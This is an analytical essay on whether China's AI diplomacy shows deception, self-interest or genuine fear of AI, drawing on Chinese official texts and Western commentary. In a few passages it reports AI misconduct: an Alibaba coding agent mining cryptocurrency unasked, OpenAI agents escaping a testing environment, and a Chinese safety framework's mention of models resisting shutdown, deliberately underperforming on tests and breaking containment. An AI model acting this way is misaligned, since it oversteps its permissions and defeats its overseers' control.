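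China responded quickly. Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman who complained of fearmongering, also said that all parties should work together on AI (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development*). The Global Times editorial *Targeting China’s AI* gives the reasoning, accusing Amodei of wanting to choke off China first, widen the gap, and only then negotiate a slowdown. This is a hostile but roughly accurate summary of the order of events in his plan. On 16 September, the same newspaper's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought the Americans calling for a slowdown and those opposing it both wanted to contain China.

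China's reaction counts against the claim that Beijing's main aim is a mutual slowdown. Beijing had a rare opening in September, when the heads of the largest American AI companies favoured one. It could have welcomed the principle and disputed the chip controls, but its spokesman complained about fearmongering and its newspapers attacked the plan's author. This is only moderate evidence, because China was bound to resist the chip controls. In the remarks the Associated Press quoted, Guo also took no position on how fast AI should advance, which left room for a slowdown on better terms.

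The same reaction fits a wish to catch up, since Amodei's plan would have slowed China down and left it still short of chips. It also fits a hope that America will slow down alone. Amodei had already committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators, whatever its competitors did, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed that the industry needed to slow its pace. A Chinese official who hoped American companies would restrain themselves would have had no reason to accept limits on China.

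But hoping for an American slowdown is different from tricking the United States into one. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reported that Amodei told CBS News the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China chose not to slow down. If Beijing had wanted to deceive the United States, it could have resolved that dilemma by falsely promising to slow down too. China's public hostility instead helped the Americans who wanted to press on. On 15 September, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China.

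The history of the talks also fits poorly with the idea that China seeks cooperation because it is behind. The Economist article reports that China has long resisted negotiating with the United States in areas where it thinks it lags, and that it often asked Washington to ease chip controls as a condition for talking about AI. An adviser to the Chinese government told the magazine that Beijing may no longer feel the need to do so, because Chinese companies have released several impressive models since April. Thome likewise sees growing confidence behind WAICO. If weakness were the main reason for China's proposals, they should have become more modest as Chinese models improved, but China founded its own international organisation in the same month that Kimi K3 appeared. Being behind explains China's demands about chips much better than it explains the rest of its AI diplomacy.

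American policy makes the motives harder to separate. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, asked what cooperation on the most advanced AI would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to the computing power behind it. A Chinese official could ask the same question because he wants chips, or because he sincerely doesn't see why China should accept limits designed to keep it in second place.

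### Fear of AI

The strongest argument that Chinese leaders are worried about AI starts from dangers that would hurt China whatever its relations with the United States. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's security research centre in Beijing, gives the examples of computer attacks, misuse of biology and autonomous weapons, whose effects can cross borders. AI might help a small group do biological damage that once required a state laboratory. Xiao also describes a danger that distrust makes worse, in which an AI system malfunctions and disrupts another country's networks, and the government there mistakes the accident for an attack and retaliates.

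A government can want protection from such accidents without trusting or liking the other side. Xiao accepts that no major power wants to fall behind, and asks for fairly modest measures: better communication about serious AI incidents, discussions about testing models, and steps to make military AI less likely to set off a crisis. Informal talks between Chinese and American experts have continued through the worst political quarrels, and Xiao, who has observed them, says many experts on both sides share the same worries.

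Chinese officials have also had specific reasons for alarm. According to The Economist, the Chinese company Alibaba disclosed in 2025 that one of its coding agents, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, had mined cryptocurrency without being asked. In March 2026 the authorities warned that a popular AI agent could leak data and banned state employees from using it. In September a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control" after OpenAI revealed that thousands of its agents had escaped a testing environment. Xue Lan told Chinese state media that models should not keep improving themselves without human involvement.

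*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is the largest collection of such remarks. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns that AI far more capable than humans could kill everyone. Some of the remarks were made well before Xi's 2026 speech. In July 2023, three months before China announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, its ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button". In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, told business and political leaders in Davos that "reckless competition among countries" could lead to a disaster that everyone had seen coming.

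Several Chinese scientists in the compilation go further. Andrew Yao, one of the country's best-known computer scientists, said in 2025 that large models would deceive people once they became intelligent enough. Zeng Yi told the Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments. Yao, Zeng and Xue all help lead CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

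A compilation of statements doesn't show why people made them. Ding's warning about reckless competition may come from fear of AI, but it is also a complaint about American policy that he could have made without any such fear. MIRI was also looking for promising signals, as the collection's title makes plain. Its October 2026 update left out China's hostile reception of Amodei's plan a month earlier. A collection of every Chinese statement on how fast or how safely to develop AI would be less encouraging.

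Zeng's signature on the letter calling for a pause is good evidence that his own fear is real, because the letter went beyond anything his government had proposed. A scientist who only repeated the official line would have had no reason to sign it. The signature is much weaker evidence of what Xi believes, since that depends on whether scientists influence the leadership. Their seats on official committees show only that the leaders are willing to hear them.

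Ren Xiao, a professor of international politics at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes a more ordinary mixture of motives. *China's Approach to AI Development and Governance* (Ren, 2025) lists safe and controllable AI among China's priorities but devotes far more space to the gap between rich and poor countries, the equal right of all states to develop AI, and the harm done by treating AI as a contest between democracy and autocracy. It also presents AI as part of China's effort to become a self-strengthening technological power, and it does not mention extinction. Ren evidently sees no conflict between wanting a stronger China and wanting international rules, and many officials may think the same way.

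China's leaders may also fear different things from Western researchers. Chen Yixin, the head of China's intelligence service, published an essay on 13 September 2026 accusing "hostile forces" of using AI to spread political rumours and warning that certain countries could use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons. He promised more international cooperation, above all with developing countries, and did not mention talks with Washington. Chatham House argues that "human control" in China effectively means control by Party bodies such as the internet regulator. The leaders' fears are very likely sincere, since a ruling party has good reason to worry about a technology that could escape its authority. But a leader who fears rumours and foreign hackers will want different agreements from one who fears that AI might kill everybody.

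If Xi thought an AI catastrophe was likely within a few years, he should have wanted a slowdown even on poor terms. China's reaction to Amodei's plan suggests that he either thinks the danger is smaller or more distant, or does not trust the Americans to keep their side of a deal. The same reasoning applies to Trump, who rejected a slowdown that month because "whoever wins AI wins", yet few people conclude that he is secretly unconcerned about every risk from AI.

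The New Indian Express column describes a model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology. In the model, two countries are developing AI. Whether each races or pauses depends on how far apart they are, how much the winner gains, how bad it would be to lose control of the technology, and how sure they are that there is a prize to win. In some conditions both pause, and in others both race. Sometimes both would like to pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. American sceptics worry about the case in which the leader pauses and the trailing country sprints to overtake it. According to the column, this danger ends when the trailing country comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, and cutting its chip supply does not end it. If the model is right, China's response to an American slowdown would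 depend partly on how much Chinese leaders fear AI.

For now, Beijing seems concerned enough about AI to talk, but not to make concessions. Two weeks after the quarrel over Amodei's essay, Beijing called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Jiang Tianjiao, an AI specialist at Fudan, told The Economist before the September summit that concrete joint steps "might also need some accident or crisis".

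### Where the readings conflict with deception

Self-interest and real concern often lead to the same proposal. The Economist article suggests, for example, that American companies could share their methods for checking whether a model's behaviour matches human goals, so that Chinese companies can develop similar ones. A Chinese official who feared rogue AI would want those methods, and so would one who wanted Chinese models to sell better abroad, because customers prefer models that behave as intended. The same official might well want them for both safety and commercial reasons.

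The self-interest and deception readings disagree about whether China hides its aims. China is open about wanting chips, markets and influence over the rules, so it can hardly be deceiving foreign governments about those aims. But it could still give false reasons for its proposals. If Xi does not fear losing control of AI and speaks of that danger only to make Chinese products look trustworthy, his proposals are self-interested and also partly deceptive.

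On the real-concern reading, this is wrong, because at least some Chinese leaders feel the fear they express. Even then, foreigners could misunderstand what those leaders fear. A listener in Nairobi who hears Xi promise to keep AI under human control may think of engineers who can switch off a dangerous machine, while Xi may mean mainly control by the Party. To call this deception, a critic would have to show that Xi wants the listener to misunderstand. Chatham House worked out the Party's meaning from how China already governs AI, which is public knowledge.

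Fear can also give a government a motive to deceive. Chinese officials see the United States as the main source of AI threats, according to The Economist. If Xi believed that American AI endangered the Party's rule, he would have a stronger reason to slow American companies by any means, including false promises, than if he cared only about exports. Proof that he is afraid would therefore show that his warnings are honest, but not that his offers of cooperation are.

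## What "hide your strength, bide your time" means and whether it still guides policy

Much of the suspicion of friendly Chinese proposals goes back to *taoguang yanghui*, a four-character foreign policy guideline usually translated as "hide your strength, bide your time". Most people credit it to Deng Xiaoping, China's dominant leader in the 1980s. If the phrase means concealing what China wants until it is strong enough to take it, and if China's leaders still follow it, then a suspicious American should expect the kind of offers that Xi makes on AI. Scholars disagree about both what the phrase means and whether it still guides policy.

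### What the phrase means

In the China Daily article *Diplomatic words of wisdom*, Yang (2011) translates the phrase, *taoguang yanghui*, literally as "hide brightness, nourish obscurity". A prince of China's Southern Dynasties (AD 420–589) used *taoguang* for sages who withdrew from public life, and writers under the Song dynasty (960–1279) used *yanghui* for quiet self-improvement. Yang concludes that the phrase recommends modest, patient work towards distant goals and has nothing to do with revenge. But a senior American diplomat who knew the saying asked Yang when China would show the United States the sword it was hiding under the table.

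The US Defense Department's 2002 report on the Chinese military treated the guideline as a means of strategic deception, and a later report translated it as "hide capacities and bide time". Chinese officials prefer the translation "keep a low profile". Zhao Qizheng, a former head of the Chinese government's information office, says the phrase describes an approach and is not a trick, according to Global Times' *Context, not history, matters for Deng’s famous phrase*. But the newspaper's English account of Zhao's interpretation still uses the words "hide our capacities and bide our time".

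The sixth edition of the Cihai, a standard Chinese reference work, defines the phrase as concealing one's talents and not letting them show. In an article on Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of the Global Times, the author infers from this definition that the phrase means not showing off, with no sense of covering up intentions or waiting to make a comeback. He thinks the American journalist Fareed Zakaria came closer with "hiding its light", an allusion to the biblical lamp under a bushel, though he finds that inexact too.

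Concealment is part of the dictionary meaning of the Chinese phrase, so "hide your strength" is not a hostile mistranslation. Chinese speakers also use the contraction *taohui* for hiding one's abilities until the right moment, which is close to what the American diplomat had in mind. However, the dictionary definition is about hiding ability, while the charge against China's AI proposals is about hiding aims. A country can play down its ability even when everyone knows its aims.

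### From Deng to Xi

In June 1989 the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing, and Western governments responded with sanctions. Hsin Chih Chen, a political scientist in Taiwan, traces the guideline to this crisis. In his version, Deng advised China to observe calmly, secure its position, cope with affairs calmly, hide its capacities and bide its time, keep a low profile and do "something worthwhile". The US Defense Department quoted a similar list, but with "never claim leadership" in place of the last item. Zhao's list also ends with a refusal to claim leadership, so the Defense Department did not invent that item.

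It is uncertain whether Deng used the exact phrase in 1989, but in 1992 he said that China had to work for some years without drawing attention to itself before it could have more influence and become a great power. This is good evidence that he saw modesty as a stage on the way to power. It is weaker evidence of concealment, because China had little strength to hide in 1992 and Deng was talking about how to gain more.

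ThinkIN China's *Taoguang Yanghui or not?* (2011) reports a talk in Beijing by Zhang Qingmin, a Peking University professor, on what the guideline had meant in practice. He said China stopped "carrying the socialist flag" and declined to lead the developing countries, although some of them wanted it to. Zhang called this a "style" of diplomacy, not a strategy. There is also evidence that the foreign ministry promoted the phrase in the mid-1990s to restrain hardliners at home, above all in the army, which is different from pretending to foreigners that China is holding back.

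Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, amended the guideline in July 2009. He told a meeting of Chinese ambassadors and other envoys that China should keep to *taoguang yanghui* while "actively" accomplishing something, adding the word "actively" to the earlier wording. The small change followed a global financial crisis that had begun in the United States, and people in China were already debating the guideline publicly. According to Zhang, most mainstream scholars wanted to keep the low profile because China was still a developing country and the approach had worked. Others thought a stronger China should speak up more, or believed that it had already dropped the guideline, citing its assertive behaviour in the South China Sea in 2010.

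Zhang also mentions people who wanted China to keep following the guideline but stop talking about it, because the strategy loses its effect once others know about it. No other Chinese participants in this debate come as close to recommending concealment. Their concern was justified, since by 2011 China's low profile was the subject of newspaper columns, Pentagon reports and a talk in a Beijing café.

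Xi went further than Hu. In October 2013 he told a conference on relations with China's neighbours, which the whole Politburo Standing Committee attended, that diplomats should "strive for achievement" (*fenfa youwei*). A few months later Yan Xuetong, a prominent Chinese scholar of international relations, wrote in *China's New Foreign Policy* (Yan, 2014) that for about twenty years China had avoided confrontation, made neither friends nor enemies, and never opposed the United States in conflicts that did not concern it. Under Xi, he wrote, it would reward countries that supported its rise, might even offer some of them security guarantees, and would punish hostile ones. In a journal article, Yan (2014) argued that the new strategy did more than the old one to create favourable conditions for China's rejuvenation, but admitted that neighbours could mistake it for aggression. In *China Must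 Not Overplay its Strategic Hand*, Yan (2017) dated the change to between 2012 and 2014.

Poh and Li saw signs that China was departing from the low profile but called Xi's first term a "transitory phase", partly because domestic problems still preoccupied him and China had little experience of wider international responsibilities. Sørensen's *The Significance of Xi Jinping's "Chinese Dream" for Chinese Foreign Policy* (2015) cites research by Glaser and Pal, whose Chinese contacts said that internal meetings and Party documents no longer referred to Deng's directive.

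Xi's conduct makes it unlikely that China was still hiding its strength, although a sceptic could argue that a government trying to hide would drop the phrase, as some of Zhang's critics had advised. His actions would not have calmed a rival while China gained strength. In 2014 he said that Asians should take care of Asia's security, which Sørensen describes as the first time since the Cold War that a Chinese leader had so clearly questioned America's role in the region. China had also declared an air defence zone over waters it disputes with Japan, and was setting up its own international bank.

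### Pillsbury's secret plan

Michael Pillsbury, a former Pentagon official, made the boldest case that China is deceiving the West in *The Hundred-Year Marathon* (2015). He claims that Chinese hawks have persuaded the West that China is harmless while they carry out a secret plan to replace the United States as the leading power by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. He says they took the plan from stratagems of the Warring States period, when rival kingdoms fought for control of China more than two thousand years ago. His evidence includes interviews with defectors, books from Beijing shops that were closed to foreigners, and classified documents.

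John F. Sullivan, a former China specialist in the US Army, checked some of Pillsbury's claims in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Hundred-Year Marathon*. Pillsbury says nobody has ever translated the *Stratagems of the Warring States* into English, and sees this as a sign that the hawks keep key texts from foreigners. Sullivan points out that several English translations exist and that a Chinese university press sells a bilingual edition. A defector also told Pillsbury that the hawks compare China with King Goujian, an ancient ruler who endured defeat and captivity, won people over with his humility, and then destroyed his conqueror. Pillsbury flew to China to confirm this. But the story is among the best known in China, and the historian Paul Cohen has compared its place there to that of David and Goliath in the West.

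Chinese officials therefore aren't revealing a plan when they show that they know the tale, just as an American general isn't revealing one when he mentions David and Goliath. Pillsbury's classified documents might be better evidence, but his readers can't examine them and have to rely on his judgement, which his mistake about the translations gives them reason to trust less.

Sullivan agrees that China would like to reach the top and has real hardliners. He doubts only that they are carrying out an ancient secret plan. *Michael Pillsbury's China Nightmare* (McKinney, 2016) makes the same objection more sarcastically, congratulating Pillsbury on discovering that China wants to be strong, prosperous and respected. *A Shaky Case for Chinese Deception* (2015), a short review in RealClearBooks, faults the book for vague evidence about how Beijing managed to hide its aims, the point that matters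 most here.

American officials have made a similar mistake with a much newer text. In November 2020 the State Department's planning staff cited a 2013 speech, in which Xi supposedly spoke of "a future where we will win the initiative and have the dominant position", as evidence that China seeks global hegemony. The commentator Hal Brands, who wants any American slowdown on AI to bind China too, cited the same translation to argue that the debate about China's intentions was getting stale.

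In *Translation Matters*, Alastair Iain Johnston, a China specialist at Harvard, shows that the original Chinese in Xi's speech is a list, "win the initiative, win the advantage, win the future", and that official English versions usually say "advantage". Chinese writers have also used the slogan to cheer on technology in Hunan province, encourage students, and praise the development of the city of Hohhot. Xi used it in a passage about building a socialism superior to capitalism, which Johnston takes to mean socialism inside China. Johnston claims only that this sentence can't settle whether China's aims are modest.

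His method can be applied to *taoguang yanghui* too. The phrase has been used by a diplomat defending China's good name, ministry officials trying to calm the army, and professors arguing that China should drop it. Anyone who treats it as code for a hidden plan has to show that China's leaders used it that way among themselves.

### Doshi's reading of Party texts

*The Long Game* (Doshi 2021) looks for evidence of a Chinese strategy in authoritative texts, in the institutions that could carry it out, and in what China then does. Rush Doshi, who later worked in the Biden administration, collected memoirs, biographies and daily records of senior officials from libraries, Chinese shopping sites, and bookshops in Taiwan and Hong Kong. He calls Pillsbury's claims somewhat overstated and says Pillsbury's book relies in key places on anecdote and personal authority, citing critiques by Jude Blanchette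 (*The Devil Is in the Footnotes*) and Johnston.

Doshi argues that China's restraint depended on how strong its leaders thought the United States was. The Tiananmen killings, America's quick victory in the 1991 Gulf War and the Soviet collapse convinced them that the United States was a powerful threat, so they adopted "hiding capabilities and biding time" and worked quietly to weaken American influence in Asia. After the 2008 financial crisis they thought America was weaker, and Hu Jintao called for China to "actively accomplish something." Doshi dates a third phase to around 2016, with Brexit and Trump's first election, and argues that China now wants to displace the United States worldwide.

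If Doshi is right, the low profile was more than a "style", because a country that was modest by temperament would have no reason to become less so when an American bank failed. Yang's own article gives Doshi some support. In it, Yang complains that people in China wanted to modify the guideline now that their country was no longer weak, so they evidently thought weakness had been the reason for it.

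But restraint that depends on power is not necessarily deceptive, since a weak country can avoid quarrels it would lose without lying to anyone. Doshi comes closest to showing deception in his account of two regional bodies that China joined in the 1990s, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum and a security forum run by South-East Asian states. China's leaders feared that Washington would use them to build a liberal order in Asia or even an Asian NATO. Doshi says China slowed the organisations down from within, used their rules to constrain the United States, and hoped that its membership would reassure neighbours who might otherwise have sided with the Americans.

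Neighbours who thought China had joined to make the organisations work would have been wrong, and Chinese leaders would have benefited from their mistake. This is the most useful precedent for reading China's AI diplomacy as deception, because it involves friendly participation with an undeclared purpose. The case is incomplete, though, because a member can want both to reassure its neighbours and to block American plans. Showing that the reassurance was deceptive would require knowing what Chinese diplomats told the neighbours they were there to do.

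Critics also think Doshi's conclusions go further than the texts he cites support. A review in Lawfare accepts that China has long seen the American-led order as its main threat and has worked for decades to limit its exposure, but says his quotations do not establish that China wants to be "the sole superpower". Other scholars doubt China has a grand strategy at all. Doshi quotes the Chinese scholar Wang Jisi, who says no strategy his compatriots could devise would cover all of China's national interests.

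Doshi also says that China's wider ambitions, including technological leadership in fields such as AI, are visible in Xi's speeches. This makes it harder to use his book to show that China is hiding something. He mostly argues that China has a long-term plan, and people can learn a great deal about that plan from what the Party publishes.

### AI ambitions in public

The State Council's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan aimed to make China the world's "primary AI innovation centre" by 2030, with interim targets for 2020 and 2025. China Media Project, a research group, notes that the plan's drafters listed a stronger international position as AI's main benefit, ahead of security and economic growth. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that AI was a "strategic lever" in the global technology race, and spoke of a "lead goose effect", after the goose that sets the course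 for its flock. Alex Colville, who wrote the group's article, doubts China's sincerity about AI safety, but says its leaders have stated "only too clearly" at home that they see AI above all as a way to raise China's global standing.

A government following Deng's advice would have kept quiet about its AI ambitions in 2017. The United States was well ahead in AI and American companies could still sell China their best chips, so Beijing had a lot to lose by alarming Washington. It announced its goal and deadline anyway, and American hawks have quoted the plan ever since. Some Chinese officials may not have expected foreigners to take it so seriously, since Chinese plans are partly signals to local governments and companies about where to invest. But that explanation doesn't involve hiding the goal either.

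China has become less discreet since then. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Moonshot AI had a stand for its Kimi K3 model. The model is open-weight, so American laboratories can download it and measure exactly how good it is. Letting a rival test your best product is close to the opposite of hiding your strength. By founding WAICO and filling it with developing countries, Xi took on a role that Zhang says China used to turn down. In Doshi's scheme, WAICO resembles the institutions that China began to launch after 2008, when it thought it could lead openly.

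China could still have a secret state programme alongside its public plan and public models, and armies don't show their best systems publicly. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether to restrict foreign access to open-source models. Such restrictions would also make Chinese progress harder for outsiders to judge. Officials might want them in order to hide China's strength, or only to stop competitors from copying Chinese technology, which is also why most American companies don't let anyone download their best models.

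All this makes it hard to explain Xi's AI proposals by "hide your strength, bide your time". For years Xi has done little to hide China's strength, which would be careless if he thought the country was still too weak to reveal it. If he thinks China is now strong enough to stop hiding, the guideline can't explain why he is proposing cooperation today.

### Hidden purposes

A hawk can reply that China no longer hides its power, only how it intends to use it. On this view, Beijing openly wants excellent models and foreign governments that rely on them, but conceals its plan to use this reliance later to coerce those governments, for example by threatening to withdraw technical support from a ministry whose leaders have criticised Beijing over Taiwan. This reply is more plausible than Pillsbury's theory, since it does not require China to have kept an enormous secret for decades. It is also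 consistent with Moonshot AI openly exhibiting its work in Shanghai.

The claim that China is hiding how it would use a lead in AI needs its own evidence, because a public ambition to lead is compatible with many different uses of the lead. Chinese leaders may not have decided. Xi might want other countries to depend on Chinese AI without knowing what he would ask of them in 2035, and he can't be hiding a plan he hasn't made. He may even expect to be tempted to abuse that power, as most leaders of powerful countries are, but a prediction that China will abuse its power one day is not a claim about what it is concealing now.

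Secrecy alone would not be enough to show deception either. Every government keeps some of its plans secret, and the 2017 plan states openly that China wants AI to support military command and defence equipment. The hawk would have to show that Chinese leaders had settled on a purpose and then misled foreigners about it. Suppose Chinese officials assured WAICO's members that they could change suppliers freely, while the Party instructed the organisation's training centres in writing to prevent them from doing so. The assurances and the written instructions together would be strong evidence of deception, but the instructions alone would show an ugly commercial strategy.

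Doshi's research shows what such evidence could look like. For the 1990s, he could compare what officials wrote for one another with what China did in regional organisations. An equivalent for AI would be a record of senior officials discussing the 2023 Initiative or WAICO before the public announcement and giving reasons they did not want foreigners to know. Doshi had to wait for memoirs and official collections, and comparable papers on AI may not appear for many years. For now, outsiders mostly have to rely on what Chinese leaders say to Chinese audiences, which the Party publishes much sooner.

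## Whether Chinese leaders say the same things at home and abroad

Comparing what Chinese leaders say at home and abroad can catch some kinds of deception, because a government that deceives foreigners still has to tell its own officials what it wants. Suppose Xi wanted foreign leaders to think he feared AI, but privately wanted Chinese companies to build it without restraint. He would have to tell Chinese regulators his real aim, or they might believe his speeches and slow the companies down.

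Politicians routinely emphasize different things at home and abroad, but a contradiction would be much more serious, for example if Xi promised the UN that people would always be able to switch AI off while the Party told Chinese engineers that they didn't need to build in an off switch. It would also matter if officials in China were told that a safety proposal had a purpose that foreigners would object to.

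The table lists six of the main texts by date.

| Date | Text | Audience | On risk and control | On competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Xi's remarks at a Politburo study session | Party leaders | Keep AI safe, reliable and controllable | AI is a "strategic lever" in the technology race |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Foreign governments | Keep AI under human control | Every country has an equal right to develop AI |
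| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | Party and state officials | Set up oversight of AI safety | Support AI as a strategic industry |
| April 2025 | Xi's remarks at a Politburo study session | Party leaders | Build warning and emergency systems | Rely on China's own strength |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | Foreign governments | Forestall loss of control | Stop overstretching national security |
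| September 2026 | Article by Chen Yixin, minister of state security | Chinese officials | Guard against rumours, hackers and spies | AI is a field of great-power rivalry |

### Risk and human control

On 31 October 2018 the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Party, met to study AI. Xi called AI a "strategic lever", but he also told the members to assess and guard against its potential risks, protect national security, and keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". People's Daily was still quoting this instruction to Chinese readers in June 2026. The Chinese text of the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China's first proposal to the world, used the same three terms in the same order and added a fourth, fairness. Xi had therefore used this safety language five years before the initiative, with senior Party officials whom he had no need to persuade of his concern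 for humanity.

The phrase about human control also appeared at home first. In September 2021 an expert committee under China's science ministry published ethical norms for Chinese researchers, companies and users of AI. The committee wrote that AI must always stay under human control and that people must have the right to halt an AI system at any time. Ambassador Zhang Jun used the phrase "stop button" to express the same idea at the Security Council in 2023.

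In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that usually sets economic policy for years ahead. In its decision, the committee told officials to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, 2025). The Economist reported in *Is Xi Jinping an AI doomer?* (August 2024) that the committee had listed AI risks alongside biological hazards and natural disasters. According to the magazine, the official study guide to the decision, which Xi reportedly edited himself, told officials to give up unrestrained growth that sacrifices safety, to regulate before harm occurs, and to keep AI controllable because the fate of all mankind depends on it.

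The guide is good evidence of real concern because officials use such guides to find out what the leadership expects of them. A leader who wanted AI regardless of the dangers would be taking a risk by telling them to put safety first. The risk is modest, because officials can ignore general advice. China Media Project notes that provincial governments constantly flouted environmental rules during the boom of the 1990s and 2000s.

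Xi led a second Politburo session on AI on 25 April 2025. *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权* ("How to keep a firm hold on the initiative in AI governance"), a commentary by Zhang on Huanqiu, quotes him as saying that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and risks. Xi asked for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response systems. Fifteen months later, in Shanghai, he recommended the same measures to the world in the same order.

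Xi's Shanghai warning about loss of control also reached Chinese readers. Two days after the speech, Xinhua published a commentary in Chinese that repeated his demand to keep AI "always under human control" and spoke of preventing it from getting out of hand and harming people. The reporters wrote that the aim was not to shackle AI, and used Xi's image of a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. On 1 December People's Daily was still quoting his call to "strengthen risk awareness". State media would have had good reason to leave the warning out if Xi had meant it only for foreigners.

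Xi's speeches and the Global AI Governance Initiative count against Nathan Leamer's claim that Beijing is telling its own citizens to build and Americans to stop. Xi tells Chinese officials to build AI and keep it under control, and he tells foreigners much the same. The Initiative contains no call for anyone to stop. The English-language state media articles about data centres that Leamer used as evidence may still fit his description.

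### The safety framework

The most detailed official warnings about AI are in the AI Safety Governance Framework, written by TC260, the committee that sets China's national cybersecurity standards. TC260 published the first version in Chinese and English in September 2024 to help carry out the 2023 Initiative. That version already included the possibility that AI could one day gather resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans.

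TC260 published a second version in September 2025 and a third in September 2026. In the third, according to MIRI, the drafters wrote that AI had shown a "self-accelerating trend" towards improving itself, and that people should watch for signs that its progress might outrun human control. They also covered reports of models that resist being shut down, deliberately do badly on tests, or break out of the environments meant to contain them. American researchers worry about the same things. The framework doesn't bind companies, but its Chinese readers include the people who write binding standards for them.

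An expert commentary published with the 2025 version of the framework said the framework would "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so help Chinese AI expand around the world, China Media Project reports. This hints at a motive that diplomats do not advertise. Alex Colville, who found the passage, suspects that looking concerned about AI may serve the Chinese government in ways that work against safety.

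This is good evidence of self-interest. It would be evidence of deceit if the expert had advised officials to talk about safety instead of providing it.

### Rivalry and national strength

Chinese leaders talk about competition much more at home. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China should use its system for mobilising resources nationwide, rely on itself and give priority to practical applications, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). He also said that China must "firmly retain the initiative" in developing and governing AI, according to *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026) by David Cowhig, who translates Chinese official writing on his blog. Cowhig also describes the government's 2025 "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through the economy, in which international cooperation is the last of six areas, after science,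 industry, consumption, public welfare and government.

Party readers are also told that China should lead. On 26 August 2026 a website run by the Party's propaganda department carried a People's Daily article by Chen Zhimin of Fudan University (2026), *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* ("Three paths by which China leads the global governance of AI"). Chen argues that China leads through its ideas, the institutions it builds and its practical help. The Global AI Governance Initiative does not describe China as the leader, and it emphasizes the equal rights of all countries. WAICO members such as Laos might be annoyed by the article if they thought they had joined as equals.

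But Chen Zhimin also writes that all countries should have an equal part in setting the rules, and he quotes Xi's line that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation and not one country's solo. He may believe that the founder of an organisation can lead it while every member has a vote, as the United States has often believed about organisations it founded. His article supports the self-interest reading, since he plainly wants China to have influence, but it doesn't show that the Chinese government promised Laos something it didn't intend to deliver.

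The Chinese government also makes little effort to hide this side of its policy from foreigners. Xinhua published Xi's remarks about self-reliance and nationwide mobilisation in English within two days. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, also in English, boasts that China has "firmly kept the initiative in AI development in its own hands" by designing its own chips. A foreigner who reads only Xi's speeches to foreign audiences will underestimate how much he wants to win, but Chinese state media make this clear in English.

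### The spy chief's article

The most revealing domestic text of 2026 is an article on the dangers of AI by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security. It appeared on 13 September in China Cyberspace, a magazine run by the internet regulator, eleven days before Xi and Trump met in Washington. Its title, as reported in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, means roughly "Build a comprehensive security barrier for AI and promote its healthy and orderly development".

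Chen Yixin starts with Xi's views on AI. In Cowhig's translation, he says that China must consider "the well-being of all humanity", as Chinese diplomats do abroad, but he also calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers". He then lists six dangers, which the Chinese finance site JRJ reprinted:

1. Hostile forces use fake videos, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours, which threatens the Party's political and ideological security.
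2. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and faster. He names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber.
3. Foreign spies use AI to collect secrets, and careless Chinese users type sensitive information into foreign chatbots.
4. Certain countries use their lead in AI, export controls and closed software to hold others back.
5. Opaque algorithms, corrupted data and automatic decisions strain the government's ability to manage society.
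6. AI is changing war, and whoever has the better algorithms for finding and striking targets can take the initiative on the battlefield.

Chen Yixin, China's top spy chief, fears people who use AI against the Party, and his list of dangers does not include an AI that escapes human control. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times report, gives an example from Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, of a fake video of Xi making an announcement. Such a video could spread quickly and cause chaos.

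The Los Angeles Times described the article as a warning that "runaway AI capabilities" could threaten Communist Party control, although Chen Yixin's six dangers do not include runaway AI. The newspaper also quoted an unnamed American official who thought the article accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government. If the official was right, the leadership's private fears resemble its published ones, which would be evidence against deception about those fears. But that evidence depends on one anonymous person's word, and it would not show that the leadership privately fears runaway AI.

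Chen Yixin did not mention loss of control, though Xi had warned foreigners about it two months earlier. An intelligence minister can be expected to focus on spies and subversion, but Chen also covered biased algorithms and chip controls, so he could have added a sentence about loss of control. The omission is some evidence that he does not rank the danger high. According to The Week, Chan thinks Chinese leaders see runaway AI as a distant problem, partly because Chinese companies lack the computing power to build it. He also told the Los Angeles Times that their concern is growing and that loss of control appears more often in official speeches and documents. These two views are consistent if the concern started low.

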